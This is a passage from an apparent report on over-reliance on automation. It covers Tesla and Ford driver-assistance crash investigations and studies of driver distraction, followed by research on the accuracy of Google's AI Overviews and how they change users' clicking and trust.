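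The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, asked Tesla to explain. In an email, Topka, the director of its defects office, warned that the function could encourage over-reliance and the use of FSD by drowsy or otherwise impaired drivers. She asked how Tesla reconciled the prompt with its own manuals, which required an attentive driver, and whether the function was connected with Tesla's statements in August that an update would reduce the need for attention. She requested a reply by 30 September 2025.

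The two prompts deserve different judgements. An alert driver who drifts for a moment can still supervise FSD, and may be safer with it on, but a sleepy driver is badly placed to supervise it. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman, drew the same distinction in a letter to the transportation secretary a year later. His office's *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026) cites an NBC News count of 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them posted in 2026. The videos show that this happens, but not how often, and they can't show that the prompt caused any of it. Some drivers told NBC that they had evaded the camera by covering it or wearing sunglasses.

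Tesla is making its alerts stricter in China. In August 2026 it recalled 2.74 million Chinese-built cars to add in-cabin driver monitoring, according to Hilotin's *Tesla recalls 2.74 million China-built Model 3 and Y EVs*. The car-news service 中国网汽车 (2026) reports that the oldest of these cars date from March 2019 and that Tesla recalled them because they gave inadequate warnings when drivers took their eyes off the road. Some owners have had seven years to get used to a car that didn't warn them properly, and may find the new alerts a nuisance. By Bansal and colleagues' definition, though, the new alerts don't make the update incompatible, just as correcting an error wouldn't, because those owners were never right to look away.

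## Driver assistance: what misuse studies and crash investigations show

Evidence on over-reliance is better for cars than for most products, because researchers can film drivers and investigators can recover data from cars that crash. Most of this evidence concerns partial automation, which the driver must supervise at all times. Under the earlier rule for when a check is worth making, watching the road is almost always worthwhile, because a look takes little effort and a missed hazard can kill someone.

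### Owners who treat their cars as self-driving

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, surveyed about 600 regular users of partial automation, about 200 for each of three systems. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports that 53% of Cadillac Super Cruise users were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, as were 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of users of Nissan and Infiniti's ProPILOT Assist. None of these systems can drive the car alone. Users of all three also said they were more likely to do things like eat or text with the system on than when driving unassisted.

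With groups of this size, chance might explain some of the gap between Cadillac and Tesla, but not the gap between either of them and Nissan. The three brands differed in design, marketing and buyers, and any of these could produce such a gap, so the survey doesn't establish that some brands inspire too much trust.

Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, while Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist require hands on the wheel nearly all the time. ProPILOT Assist keeps lane centering on when the driver adjusts the steering, whereas Autopilot turns it off. These differences could easily change how much responsibility drivers feel. The Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a British government review, describes a French simulator study in which drivers with their hands off the wheel felt that the system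 would manage by itself, while those with their hands on it felt that they were still in charge.

The marketing and the owners differed too. Television advertisements for Super Cruise showed drivers patting their laps and clapping along to a song. The name Autopilot, the subject of a later California ruling, suggests the systems that fly airliners, while ProPILOT Assist has a word for help in its name. Most Super Cruise and Autopilot owners were men, while ProPILOT owners were split about evenly. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, and a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35.

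Cadillac and Nissan are both old, familiar names, yet Cadillac owners gave the most worrying answers and Nissan owners the least. How long people have known a maker therefore also can't explain the results alone. IIHS suggests that design and marketing contributed to the differences. That is reasonable, but the survey couldn't separate those causes either.

"Comfortable" is also a loose measure of behaviour, and some Super Cruise users may have been thinking of the hands-free driving their system allows. Other answers are closer to evidence of misuse. About 40% of Super Cruise and Autopilot users said the system had at some point switched off and would not restart, which happens in both systems when a driver keeps ignoring warnings. Some had confused this lockout with a temporary pause, so the true share is probably lower. Many drivers also said they had suddenly had to take over, sometimes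 while doing something they shouldn't have been doing.

### A month with Volvo's Pilot Assist

In *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab filmed drivers instead of asking them questions. They lent 29 people in the Boston area a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks each. The car's partial automation, Pilot Assist, is designed for drivers to keep at least one hand on the wheel. Analysts reviewed video of motorway driving and recorded when drivers used their hands and eyes for something other than driving, such as holding a phone, eating or using the touchscreen.

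The driver assistance in the study's cars also changed quietly. During routine servicing in June 2017 and July 2018, Volvo dealers installed software updates that the researchers had not asked for. The paperwork recorded each update but gave little detail about what had changed. After the first update, a researcher who knew the cars well test-drove one and found that the steering assistance now stayed on in places where it used to drop out, such as curves and exits without lane lines. The second update made the warnings to hold the wheel more insistent. Few owners would have had the experience to identify the first change themselves.

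The updates split the drivers into three groups. The table shows the percentage of time each group spent on distracting tasks and the hours of Pilot Assist driving on which the figures are based.

| Drivers | Weeks | Driving manually | Using Pilot Assist | Hours with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either update (10) | 1–2 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 1.6 |
| | 3–4 | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| After the first update (10) | 1–2 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 2.4 |
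| | 3–4 | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| After both updates (9) | 1–2 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.0 |
| | 3–4 | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

In the first two groups, people were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it at the start, but more distracted with it by the end. This looks like complacency developing within a month. The brand stayed the same throughout, so trust in Volvo can't by itself explain the rise.

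But the rise is based on very little driving. In the last two weeks, the ten drivers in the second group used Pilot Assist for a total of about 36 minutes and spent about nine of them on distracting tasks. One long distraction by a single driver could account for much of that time. In the first group, the rise in overall distraction with Pilot Assist wasn't statistically significant. Over the whole month, both groups spent about 11% of their Pilot Assist time on distracting tasks, slightly less than the 14% and 12% of their time driving manually. These percentages therefore don't fully support IIHS's press summary, which describes all three groups as more distracted when they used the system.

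The third group provides much more data. Its members were distracted for about a third of their time with Pilot Assist throughout the month, about twice as much as when they drove manually. They may have become complacent within a few trips, or the smoother steering may have encouraged them. However, the researchers had also recruited this group for heavy motorway driving and given it an introduction that stressed the system's benefits, while the earlier groups had heard more about its limits. Reagan and colleagues think the updates probably had some influence but can't separate it from the other factors.

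The more insistent warnings didn't prevent any of this. They came on when drivers let go of the wheel, and drivers in the third group kept a hand on it about 98% of the time, so they could still eat or use a phone with the other.

Drivers also chose when to switch Pilot Assist on. A driver who was going to eat anyway may turn it on first. The difference between assisted and manual driving therefore reflects both the system's effect on drivers and their reasons for using it.

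### Learning to satisfy Autopilot's reminders

In another study by IIHS and AgeLab, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot monitored drivers' attention only through a sensor that detected turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected no force for a while, the system showed a reminder, then a series of stronger alerts, and finally slowed the car to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

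IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that the volunteers drove just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. This count overstates their inattention, because in about half of the cases the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough. Only 72 warnings escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout. One driver caused 12 of the lockouts.

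Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalations fell by 64%. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore a reminder and how small a nudge would clear it. Around the time of a reminder, they looked away from the road, took both hands off the wheel and did other things more often than before. They also took their hands off again sooner after a reminder stopped. An engineer who counted only escalations would have thought drivers were becoming much more attentive.

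It is hard to say how much more dangerous this made their driving. Each reminder was about half a second shorter after the first week, and long lapses of attention are riskier than short ones. But IIHS points out that when short lapses become frequent enough, the attentive moments between them don't help much. Tesla has since added a camera that tracks the driver's eyes, so these results apply to an older version of the system, but they are still good evidence of how quickly people learn to satisfy a monitor that measures something other than attention.

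### What drivers learn from experience

Experience had better effects in some of the research described earlier. Over six months, people who had just bought cars with driver assistance learned more about its limits, and drivers who had seen a function do something unexpected tended to trust it less. These results are compatible with the film of drivers becoming more distracted. Over the same few months, a driver can learn that the car takes sharp bends badly, which makes trust more specific, and also that it can hold its lane on a straight motorway for an hour, which makes it tempting to pick up a phone.

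The most serious hazards may be too rare for drivers to learn from. The volunteers in the Tesla study averaged about 860 miles each with Autopilot on. If a potentially fatal situation that the system can't handle came up once in 20,000 miles, a driver would have about a 4% chance of meeting it in that distance. About 96% of drivers would finish the month having learned only about the system's ordinary faults.

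For the British review, researchers at the National Centre for Social Research began with 6,210 papers, used a language model to discard about 1,000 irrelevant ones, and read 59 studies closely. They conclude that drivers generally trust partial automation and that trust usually rises with familiarity. They also find that people often overestimate what these systems can do, and that over-trust is associated with less attention and more phone use.

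Many people seem to know that they must supervise the car, but not why. The review cites research by Zhang and colleagues on Autopilot, in which participants mostly agreed that drivers must monitor it (3.87 on a five-point scale). Yet only 9% of the more than 700 participants knew that it couldn't accurately detect pedestrians at night, and about 20% wrongly thought that drivers could take their hands off the wheel. Some participants didn't own a Tesla, so owners may know more.

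Drivers' ratings of their own knowledge are a poor guide to what they know. In two of the studies, drivers rated their understanding highly but did badly when tested, especially on the system's limits. A Chinese study found that self-ratings and test results mostly agreed, although the researchers were wary of comparing scores from different scales.

The Department for Transport wanted evidence for regulating newer systems, including some that will start manoeuvres such as lane changes on their own. The review warns against relying too heavily on its findings for that purpose. Of the 59 studies, 27 were American and only one was British, and 21 took place in simulators. Many participants were students, carmakers' employees or people with no experience of partial automation. The studies also produced conflicting results on whether partial automation reduces drivers' engagement and mental workload.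 The review is good evidence that misunderstanding is widespread, but it can't show how often this leads to a crash.

### NHTSA's Autopilot inquiry

NHTSA, the American car safety regulator, reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 that might have involved Autopilot. It excluded 489 because there was too little data, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was unrelated for some other reason. Fourteen people died in the remaining 467 crashes.

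NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts these into three types. The last column of the table shows crashes that happened after Tesla installed a fix, based on a preliminary count in NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024).

| Type of crash | Original inquiry | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle in its way | 211 | 9 |
| The car left the road after the driver had switched off the steering by accident | 111 | 5 |
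| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 6 |
| Total | 467 | 20 |

The 211 frontal crashes are the best evidence of over-reliance, because NHTSA judged that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. In the accidental switch-offs, drivers nudged the wheel, which cancelled the steering but left the cruise control running. The car carried on at speed with nobody steering because the drivers thought the steering function was still on, a mistake known as mode confusion. In the crashes on slippery roads, drivers were using Autopilot in conditions that Tesla advised against, but people also skid in cars without it, so these crashes are weaker evidence of over-reliance.

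NHTSA compared Autopilot with other makers' systems and concluded that it encouraged confidence, because it did a lot of the driving and was easy to switch on, but did little to make sure that drivers paid attention. The agency called the result a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part.

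This explanation concerns the system's design rather than Tesla's reputation. NHTSA didn't ask drivers how much they trusted the company, or whether they would have behaved differently in another maker's car with the same controls. Drivers without automation also hit stopped vehicles, but the inquiry's summary doesn't give the rate for them, so the crash counts have no baseline for comparison.

### The recall and what followed

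In December 2023 Tesla recalled all of its roughly two million American cars with Autopilot. The company accepted in its filing that the controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update that enlarged the attention warnings on some models and made driver monitoring stricter just after Autopilot was switched on and near traffic lights and stop signs away from motorways. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings could lose Autopilot for a week.

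To reduce mode confusion, Tesla added an option to start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk instead of two. With that option, a driver who accidentally cancels the steering also cancels the cruise control, so the car slows noticeably. But in existing cars, the option was off until owners found it in a menu, and they could switch it off again, even while driving. Owners can therefore miss a new safety function just as they miss other new functions.

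NHTSA closed its inquiry on 25 April 2024 and on the same day opened a query into whether the recall had worked. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites the 20 later crashes, none with a reported injury, and early tests of repaired cars. When testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. Tesla had since altered the sensitivity of the extra monitoring and released other updates, outside the recall, to reduce skidding and crashes in turning lanes.

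The mix of crash types was almost the same after the remedy as before. Frontal crashes, for instance, made up 45% of both totals. This doesn't suggest that the remedy worked especially well against any one type, but 20 crashes is a small sample, and the mix can stay the same while the total falls. To find out whether crashes had become rarer, NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly mileage driven with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the remedy.

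By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (98.8%), according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Few recalls that require a garage visit could reach that rate, but the figure does not measure whether drivers pay attention. NHTSA does not appear to have published a decision on the query by early December 2026, so it is probably still open.

The query does not cover Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable system, which NHTSA is investigating separately. One investigation, which NHTSA escalated in March 2026, covers 3.2 million cars and concerns whether FSD fails to detect poor visibility or warn drivers about it (Claims Journal, *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers*, 2026). Another concerns more than 50 reports of traffic violations. Both are mainly about what the software does, but a driver who expects FSD to see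 through fog also has a calibration problem.

### Why an engaged system does not prove over-reliance

If drivers use partial automation for 40% of their motorway miles and it has no effect on safety, it will still be on in about 40% of their motorway crashes. To show that over-reliance explains why a particular driver didn't act, investigators also need evidence of what the driver was doing, whether an attentive person could have avoided the crash, and whether this driver would have paid more attention without the system.

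On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 in Katy, Texas, drove straight on at the end of a residential street and into a house, killing someone inside. The driver told police that the car's self-driving software, FSD, was on (Fortune, 2026). He had engaged it, but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to the floor, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). The car was doing more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed.

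A database that recorded only whether the system was engaged would group this crash with those in which the driver relied on the system and the car hit something. In this crash, the driver was controlling the speed with the pedal. The NTSB hasn't determined the probable cause or explained why he pressed the pedal, so it is too early to rule out that a mistaken belief about FSD played some part. But nothing published so far shows that he was leaving the driving to the software.

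The federal reporting rule is even broader, requiring carmakers to report certain crashes if partial automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. This stops a company from leaving out crashes in which the system switched off just before impact, but it also includes crashes in which the driver had been back in control for up to 30 seconds, long enough to travel about six-tenths of a mile at 73 mph.

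In April 2025, a Model Y left a Missouri motorway and hit a guardrail, killing its 64-year-old driver. Local reports didn't mention driver assistance. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver*, matched the crash to a report that Tesla had filed under the federal rule. Tesla had blacked out its description of what happened and the field showing whether the system was operating where it was designed to. Autopilot may have been on, as the headline says, but the public record doesn't show whether the system steered off the road, the driver had just taken over, or she had fallen ill. Tesla holds the car's data and could answer at least some of these questions.

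### Two crashes with Ford's BlueCruise

Investigators can say much more when they have data on the driver's eyes. In February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free mode, hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered.

There is strong evidence that an attentive driver could have reacted. The road was lit and straight enough for a driver to see the Honda from 1,300 feet away, or about 12 seconds before reaching it, and a car further ahead had changed lanes to avoid it. The Ford's camera-based monitoring system had warned its driver twice about looking away, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds he looked at the road for about one second, and his final glance lasted 0.2 seconds. He said he had been looking at the screen for directions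 to a charging station.

NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) blames distraction and over-reliance. The investigators reasoned that the driver understood what BlueCruise could and couldn't do, had received two warnings, and still only glanced briefly at the road. So understanding the system did not protect him. Ford's monitoring didn't help much either, because a brief glance ahead reset its timer.

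The weak point in the investigators' conclusion is that they can't know what the driver would have done with BlueCruise off. People also stare at navigation screens when driving without automation. The investigators' definition of over-reliance includes using an automated system without properly monitoring it, which would cover almost any distracted driver with the system on. Still, their conclusion is probably right, because few people steering by hand at 75 mph would look at the road for only one second in five.

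The second crash, in Philadelphia a week later, is a much weaker case. Another Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at about 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit when it hit two stopped cars, killing both their drivers. The investigators estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal limit. The camera recorded her as looking ahead for the last five seconds, but an image shows what looks like a phone in her hand, in her line of sight. A car in front, which swerved away at some point, may also have hidden the stopped cars until late.

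In a press release, the NTSB (2026) said that over-reliance contributed to both crashes. The full report gives a more qualified account of the Philadelphia crash. It lists alcohol, speeding and disengagement that was "likely" due to phone use and over-reliance, and says these factors may have interacted. The investigators never interviewed the driver and couldn't find out how well she knew BlueCruise. A drunk driver holding a phone might well have hit those cars without BlueCruise, but the system made it easier to drive in that state by letting her go through roadworks at 72 mph with her hands off the wheel.

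Crash reports are also a poor way to compare brands. The NTSB found that carmakers differ in how they learn of crashes and in how many they report, and that Ford's data link didn't transmit direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag going off. A company whose cars transmit more crash data will appear to have more crashes, whether or not its customers trust its driver assistance too much.

### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

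IIHS (2024) and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), found no increase in crashes among cars with partial automation compared with similar cars without it, but also little sign of a benefit. If over-reliance were common and nothing offset it, the cars with partial automation should crash more.

In HLDI's analysis of insurance claims, Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles. Adding ProPILOT Assist, a partial automation system, brought no further reduction. BMWs with collision warnings and automatic braking had 13% fewer such claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer. Partial automation again brought no significant further reduction.

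Claims data include many minor collisions on slow roads, where few people use partial automation, so they could hide a benefit on motorways. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore looked at police reports from 17 states, which at first seemed to show such a benefit. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 62% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead than Rogues without any crash avoidance features. Rogues with automatic braking and adaptive cruise control but no lane centering had 54% fewer.

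The extra benefit was just as large on slow roads as on fast ones, even though below 37 mph the lane centering works only behind another vehicle, so something else about the cars or their drivers was probably responsible. Headlights are a good candidate, because the difference was greatest in the dark and Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better headlights. The BMWs showed no significant effect on lane-departure crashes.

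IIHS's president, David Harkey, called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". In March 2026, the head of the NTSB said that people often rely too much on hands-free systems and end up watching their screens (Funk, 2026, *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren’t actually safer*). However, the cars in the IIHS studies were five to eleven years old when IIHS reported the results, and newer systems may do better.

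Tesla's own safety reports, by contrast, show more miles between crashes when Autopilot is on than when it is off. Differences in road type alone could produce such a gap. Suppose cars crash 0.5 times per million miles on motorways and twice per million miles on other roads, whether or not the system is on. If 90% of assisted miles but only 30% of unassisted miles are on motorways, the crash rate is 0.65 per million assisted miles and 1.55 per million unassisted miles. Assisted driving then looks 58% safer, even though the system has made no difference.

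A finding of no overall effect doesn't rule out over-reliance. Adaptive cruise control keeps a longer gap to the car ahead, which should prevent some crashes, but drivers who look at their phones because the car is steering will cause others. These effects could roughly cancel out. IIHS and HLDI used insurance claims and police reports that didn't record whether the system was on, so the data can't show how many crashes it prevented or helped cause.

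## AI answers and summaries in search, phones and office software

Most research on Google's AI Overviews measures whether people open any of the pages listed below the overview, because someone who believes a wrong answer leaves very little trace. Misplaced trust is easier to observe in drivers, since a camera can record them when they stop watching the road.

### Removing the overviews

The best evidence on clicks comes from a field experiment reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026). Americans who mainly used Google and Chrome installed a browser extension that recorded their searches for two weeks in early 2026. Of the 1,065 participants, 396 saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension deleted every AI Overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up.

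About 42% of the searches triggered an overview. On those searches, people who could see it clicked an average of 0.38 ordinary links, while people whose extension had hidden it clicked 0.61. The overview cut clicks by 38% and raised the share of searches with no click to an outside site from 54% to 72%. On searches that triggered no overview, the extension had nothing to hide, and the two groups clicked about equally often (0.63 and 0.66), which is strong evidence that the overviews caused the difference. The overviews did not detectably change how often people searched.

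People were just as satisfied without the overviews. Both groups rated their satisfaction, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5. More than 95% of each group said they had noticed no change to the search page or weren't sure. The researchers read the comments of those who weren't sure and found nobody who had worked out what the extension did.

This result suggests that many people don't think of the overview as a separate feature with its own track record. But a more ordinary explanation is that Google shows overviews on only some searches, so two weeks without them might not seem odd. The survey also asked only whether people had noticed a change, so it doesn't show whether they knew that a machine had written some of their answers.

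A third group of 295 people got Google's chat-based AI Mode for every query. Many dropped out, and some installed other extensions to get the plain list of links back. Even those who stayed rated their search experience at only about 3 out of 5. People evidently can resist a new function when it replaces the page they know, which makes it more notable that so few missed the overviews or welcomed their removal.

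The overviews reduced clicks only when they appeared above all the links, as more than 80% of them did. There, they cut clicks from 0.60 to 0.32 per search. When they appeared lower down, hiding them made no difference to clicks. But Google chose the positions, so the searches with lower overviews may also have been different kinds of searches.

Before the experiment, Agarwal and Sen asked participants how much they trusted AI-generated information. When overviews were visible, people with high trust clicked about 0.10 fewer links per search than the rest. When overviews were hidden, the gap was 0.02. This change was not statistically significant, though it was in the direction one would expect if trust in AI leads people to accept the overviews. For people who felt comfortable using AI tools, the equivalent gap fell from 0.14 to 0.01, a significant change. Neither measure concerns trust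 in Google, and the experiment can't show what effect the Google name had because every participant already used Google as their main search engine.

### What people do next in ordinary browsing

An earlier observational study, Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and on 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary on only 1% of visits to pages with one. They also ended their browsing session more often after visiting a page with a summary (26% of visits) than after visiting a page without one (16%).

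Questions and long searches are more likely to produce AI overviews, and people might click less after such searches anyway. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tested this with the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. The differences in clicking remained after they adjusted for the length and form of the search and for each person's habits. The data are observational, so the researchers don't claim that the overviews caused the differences.

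The experiment suggests that the simple comparison was fairly accurate. Among people who saw Google as usual in 2026, clicks were 40% lower on searches with an overview than on searches without one. The overviews themselves reduced clicks by 38% on the searches where they appeared.

Pew's measures are rough in other ways. Pew collected the result pages in April, after people had made the searches, so some people may have seen a different page from the one in the data. It also counted a session as ended when someone left the browser for five seconds or more, which would include switching to a messaging app to pass on the answer.

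### How accurate the overviews are

Trusting an overview without opening its sources is risky only if overviews are often wrong. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) compared overviews with the pages they cited. They ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026, then used a language model to split the resulting overviews into 98,020 claims and look for support for each claim in the cited pages.

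They found that 11.0% of the claims had no proper support. For 7.0% of all claims, none of the cited pages they could check mentioned the point. For 2.7%, a cited page contradicted the claim, and for 1.4% the cited pages disagreed with each other. One overview described Artemis II, a crewed space mission, as orbiting the Moon, but according to its source the craft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

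An unsupported claim can still be true. The method also missed some real support, because the researchers didn't collect text from sites such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, which many overviews cite. If those sites supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Some claims about weather forecasts and school closures were also wrongly marked as unsupported because the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them. Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

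Support was highest on topics where mistakes could do the most harm, at 94.8% of claims in health and 93.7% in politics. Someone who accepts health overviews more readily than sports ones may therefore be responding to a real difference. But about 1 in 19 health claims still lacked support, and an average overview contains 13 claims.

A second test, by the AI company Oumi for the New York Times, checked whether the answers were right. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers. The overviews were right 85% of the time in October, when Google used its Gemini 2 model, and 91% of the time in February, when it used Gemini 3.

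Over the same period, the links became less useful for checking answers. The linked pages did not fully support 37% of the correct answers in October and 56% in February. The share of overviews that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% to 40%, even though the answers had improved. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) is the company's own account of the test. Its title fits the results only if a correct answer can still be untrustworthy. That usage is defensible for readers who want to verify an answer, but misleading for those who only want to know how often Google is wrong.

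Google told the Times that the study had "serious holes". Its spokesperson, Ned Adriance, said that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. The second objection is a good one, because OpenAI built SimpleQA from questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, so the error rate on ordinary searches may well be lower. Oumi also checked the answers with its own AI model, which can make mistakes. According to Search Engine Land, Google also pointed to its ranking and safety systems for reducing spam and its long-standing warnings that AI responses can contain mistakes. None of this explains why the links supported the answers less well in the second test than in the first, since both used the same benchmark.

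Much of the difference between the two studies' support figures comes from whether they count single claims or whole answers. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found support for 89% of claims, while Oumi found that only 44% of correct answers were fully supported. In the study by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, only 41.9% of overviews had support for every claim, which is close to Oumi's figure. A reader who checks one sentence will usually find support for it, but checking a whole overview will more often than not reveal an unsupported claim.

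Judging a source by its site works much less well for AI overviews than for ordinary search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found that overviews cited more credible sites, on average, than the ordinary results on the same page, but that the quality of the sources had little to do with whether the overviews' claims matched them.

### Why estimates of how often overviews appear differ

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery saw AI overviews on 13.7% of searches in spring 2026, while Agarwal and Sen had recorded them on 42% a few weeks earlier. The figures probably differ mainly because the two studies looked at different searches. The lower figure comes from Google's list of trending searches, half of which were about sport and most only a few words long. The higher one comes from whatever participants looked up on their computers.

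The date of collection also matters when comparing these figures with older ones. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran the same 12,000 searches in 2024 and 2025 for *The Rise of AI Search*, so any change had to come from Google and not from people's habits.

| Study | Searches | Date | Share with an overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aral and colleagues, US results | Fixed set from nine collections | 2024 | 42% |
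| Aral and colleagues, US results | The same set | 2025 | 67% |
| Pew Research Center | Real searches by 900 adults | March 2025 | 18% |
| Agarwal and Sen | Real searches on computers | January–February 2026 | 42% |
| Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery | Trending searches | March–April 2026 | 13.7% |

Among the trending searches, 64.7% of questions produced an overview, compared with 9.5% of other searches. This difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because at those rates about 59% of searches would have to be questions for overviews to appear on 42% of them, which seems too many. Longer searches and different topics probably explain much of the rest. The crawler also ran each trending search in a fresh browser with no history, unlike a real user.

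A single figure for how often Google shows AI answers is not very informative, because people who type full questions see many more AI overviews than people who type names. Those who type full questions may also know the least about the subject.

Google also changes which topics get overviews. Aral and colleagues found AI answers on 1% of Covid searches in 2024 and 66% in 2025. A user who had learned in 2024 that Google showed only ordinary links for Covid searches would usually have been wrong a year later. The change gave them no reason to expect a different kind of answer from their usual way of searching.

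### What fewer clicks can and can't show

A person who looks up a film's release year, reads it in the overview and closes the page has got what they wanted. Before overviews, they might have clicked a link to find the answer rather than to check it. The lost click hurts the website's owner but not necessarily the user. Equal satisfaction in both groups is consistent with this, but also with people being wrong and not knowing it.

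The earlier rule for when a check is worth making gives a rough idea of how often it is reasonable to skip one. If 9% of answers are wrong, as in Oumi's second test, and a check would catch the error, checking is worthwhile only when a mistake would be more than about 11 times as bad as the inconvenience of checking. For a one-minute check, the mistake would have to be worse than losing 11 minutes. Few errors about film dates are that bad, but an error about a dose or a tax deadline easily could be.

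Poor links make checking less worthwhile. Suppose opening the cited page reveals only half of the errors, because the page often doesn't address the point. The harm from a mistake then has to be 22 times the effort of checking to justify the check. People may sensibly click fewer bad links, and a researcher who counted only clicks would mistake this for growing trust.

Clicks don't consistently rise or fall with trust, because a click can come from curiosity, doubt or a wish to read on. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), which reports an experiment with 4,927 American adults, found that participants with greater trust in AI search results clicked more of the links in them but spent less time on the results.

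It has also become less clear what counts as checking an answer. Someone who doubts a chatbot may look the question up on Google and read an AI Overview, which is also machine-written and may contain the same mistake. Yazan and colleagues had to count AI and non-AI sources separately for this reason, and they note that search engines' AI summaries change often enough to complicate such experiments.

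Clicks alone therefore can't show over-reliance, which means accepting known errors when a check was worthwhile. Researchers would also need to know what the same people would have believed without the overview, since ordinary web pages contain errors too. The Decoder points out that the Oumi test has no such comparison. Over-reliance is hard to study in real browsing because researchers can't responsibly show people a false overview about their medicines, though they can hide a true one without doing much harm.

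### Experiments with wrong answers

*Can You Tell Me?* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants answered yes-or-no health questions using either a page of ten links, a page with an AI Overview or a chat assistant. Participants gave fewer correct answers when the overview they saw contained a wrong one. They also opened few pages, perhaps because they could find a yes or no in the short extracts under the links.

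This is direct evidence that wrong overviews mislead people on a subject where errors matter. The researchers connect it with older findings on featured snippets, the web page extracts that Google placed above its results for years before AI Overviews. People tended to adopt the answer shown there too, so part of the problem may have little to do with AI or trust in it.

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, had people compare products using either ordinary search or a tool built on a language model. According to Aral and colleagues' summary, people using the AI tool took half as long, and were about as accurate as with ordinary search when the model was right but much less accurate when it was wrong.

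Records of the last task in the first experiment show that people followed the tool closely. Of the 51 people using it, 30 asked it only one question. All 23 who got a wrong answer from it handed in a wrong answer, and all 7 who got the right answer handed in the right one. Most of those who went wrong had pasted in the task's instructions, while those who got it right had put the question in their own words. Nobody who saw a wrong answer asked about the same product and feature again, though a second query would have taken only seconds.

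People nevertheless liked the AI tool much better, rating the experience 4.41 compared with 3.10 for ordinary search. Satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether people were misled. Agarwal and Sen's participants might have given the same ratings whether overviews left them better or worse informed.

These experiments used earlier systems than the one Google runs today, and people have fewer chances to be misled as the answers improve. They also compared different tools or different answers under the same name. Like the 1993 flight simulation, they suggest that people can miss errors even without a trusted brand to reassure them.

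### Citations that raise trust without supporting it

Li and Aral tested what makes people believe an AI search result. They took answers from Google's AI Overviews on nine subjects, including inflation, vaccines and gun control, and varied the presentation. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was.

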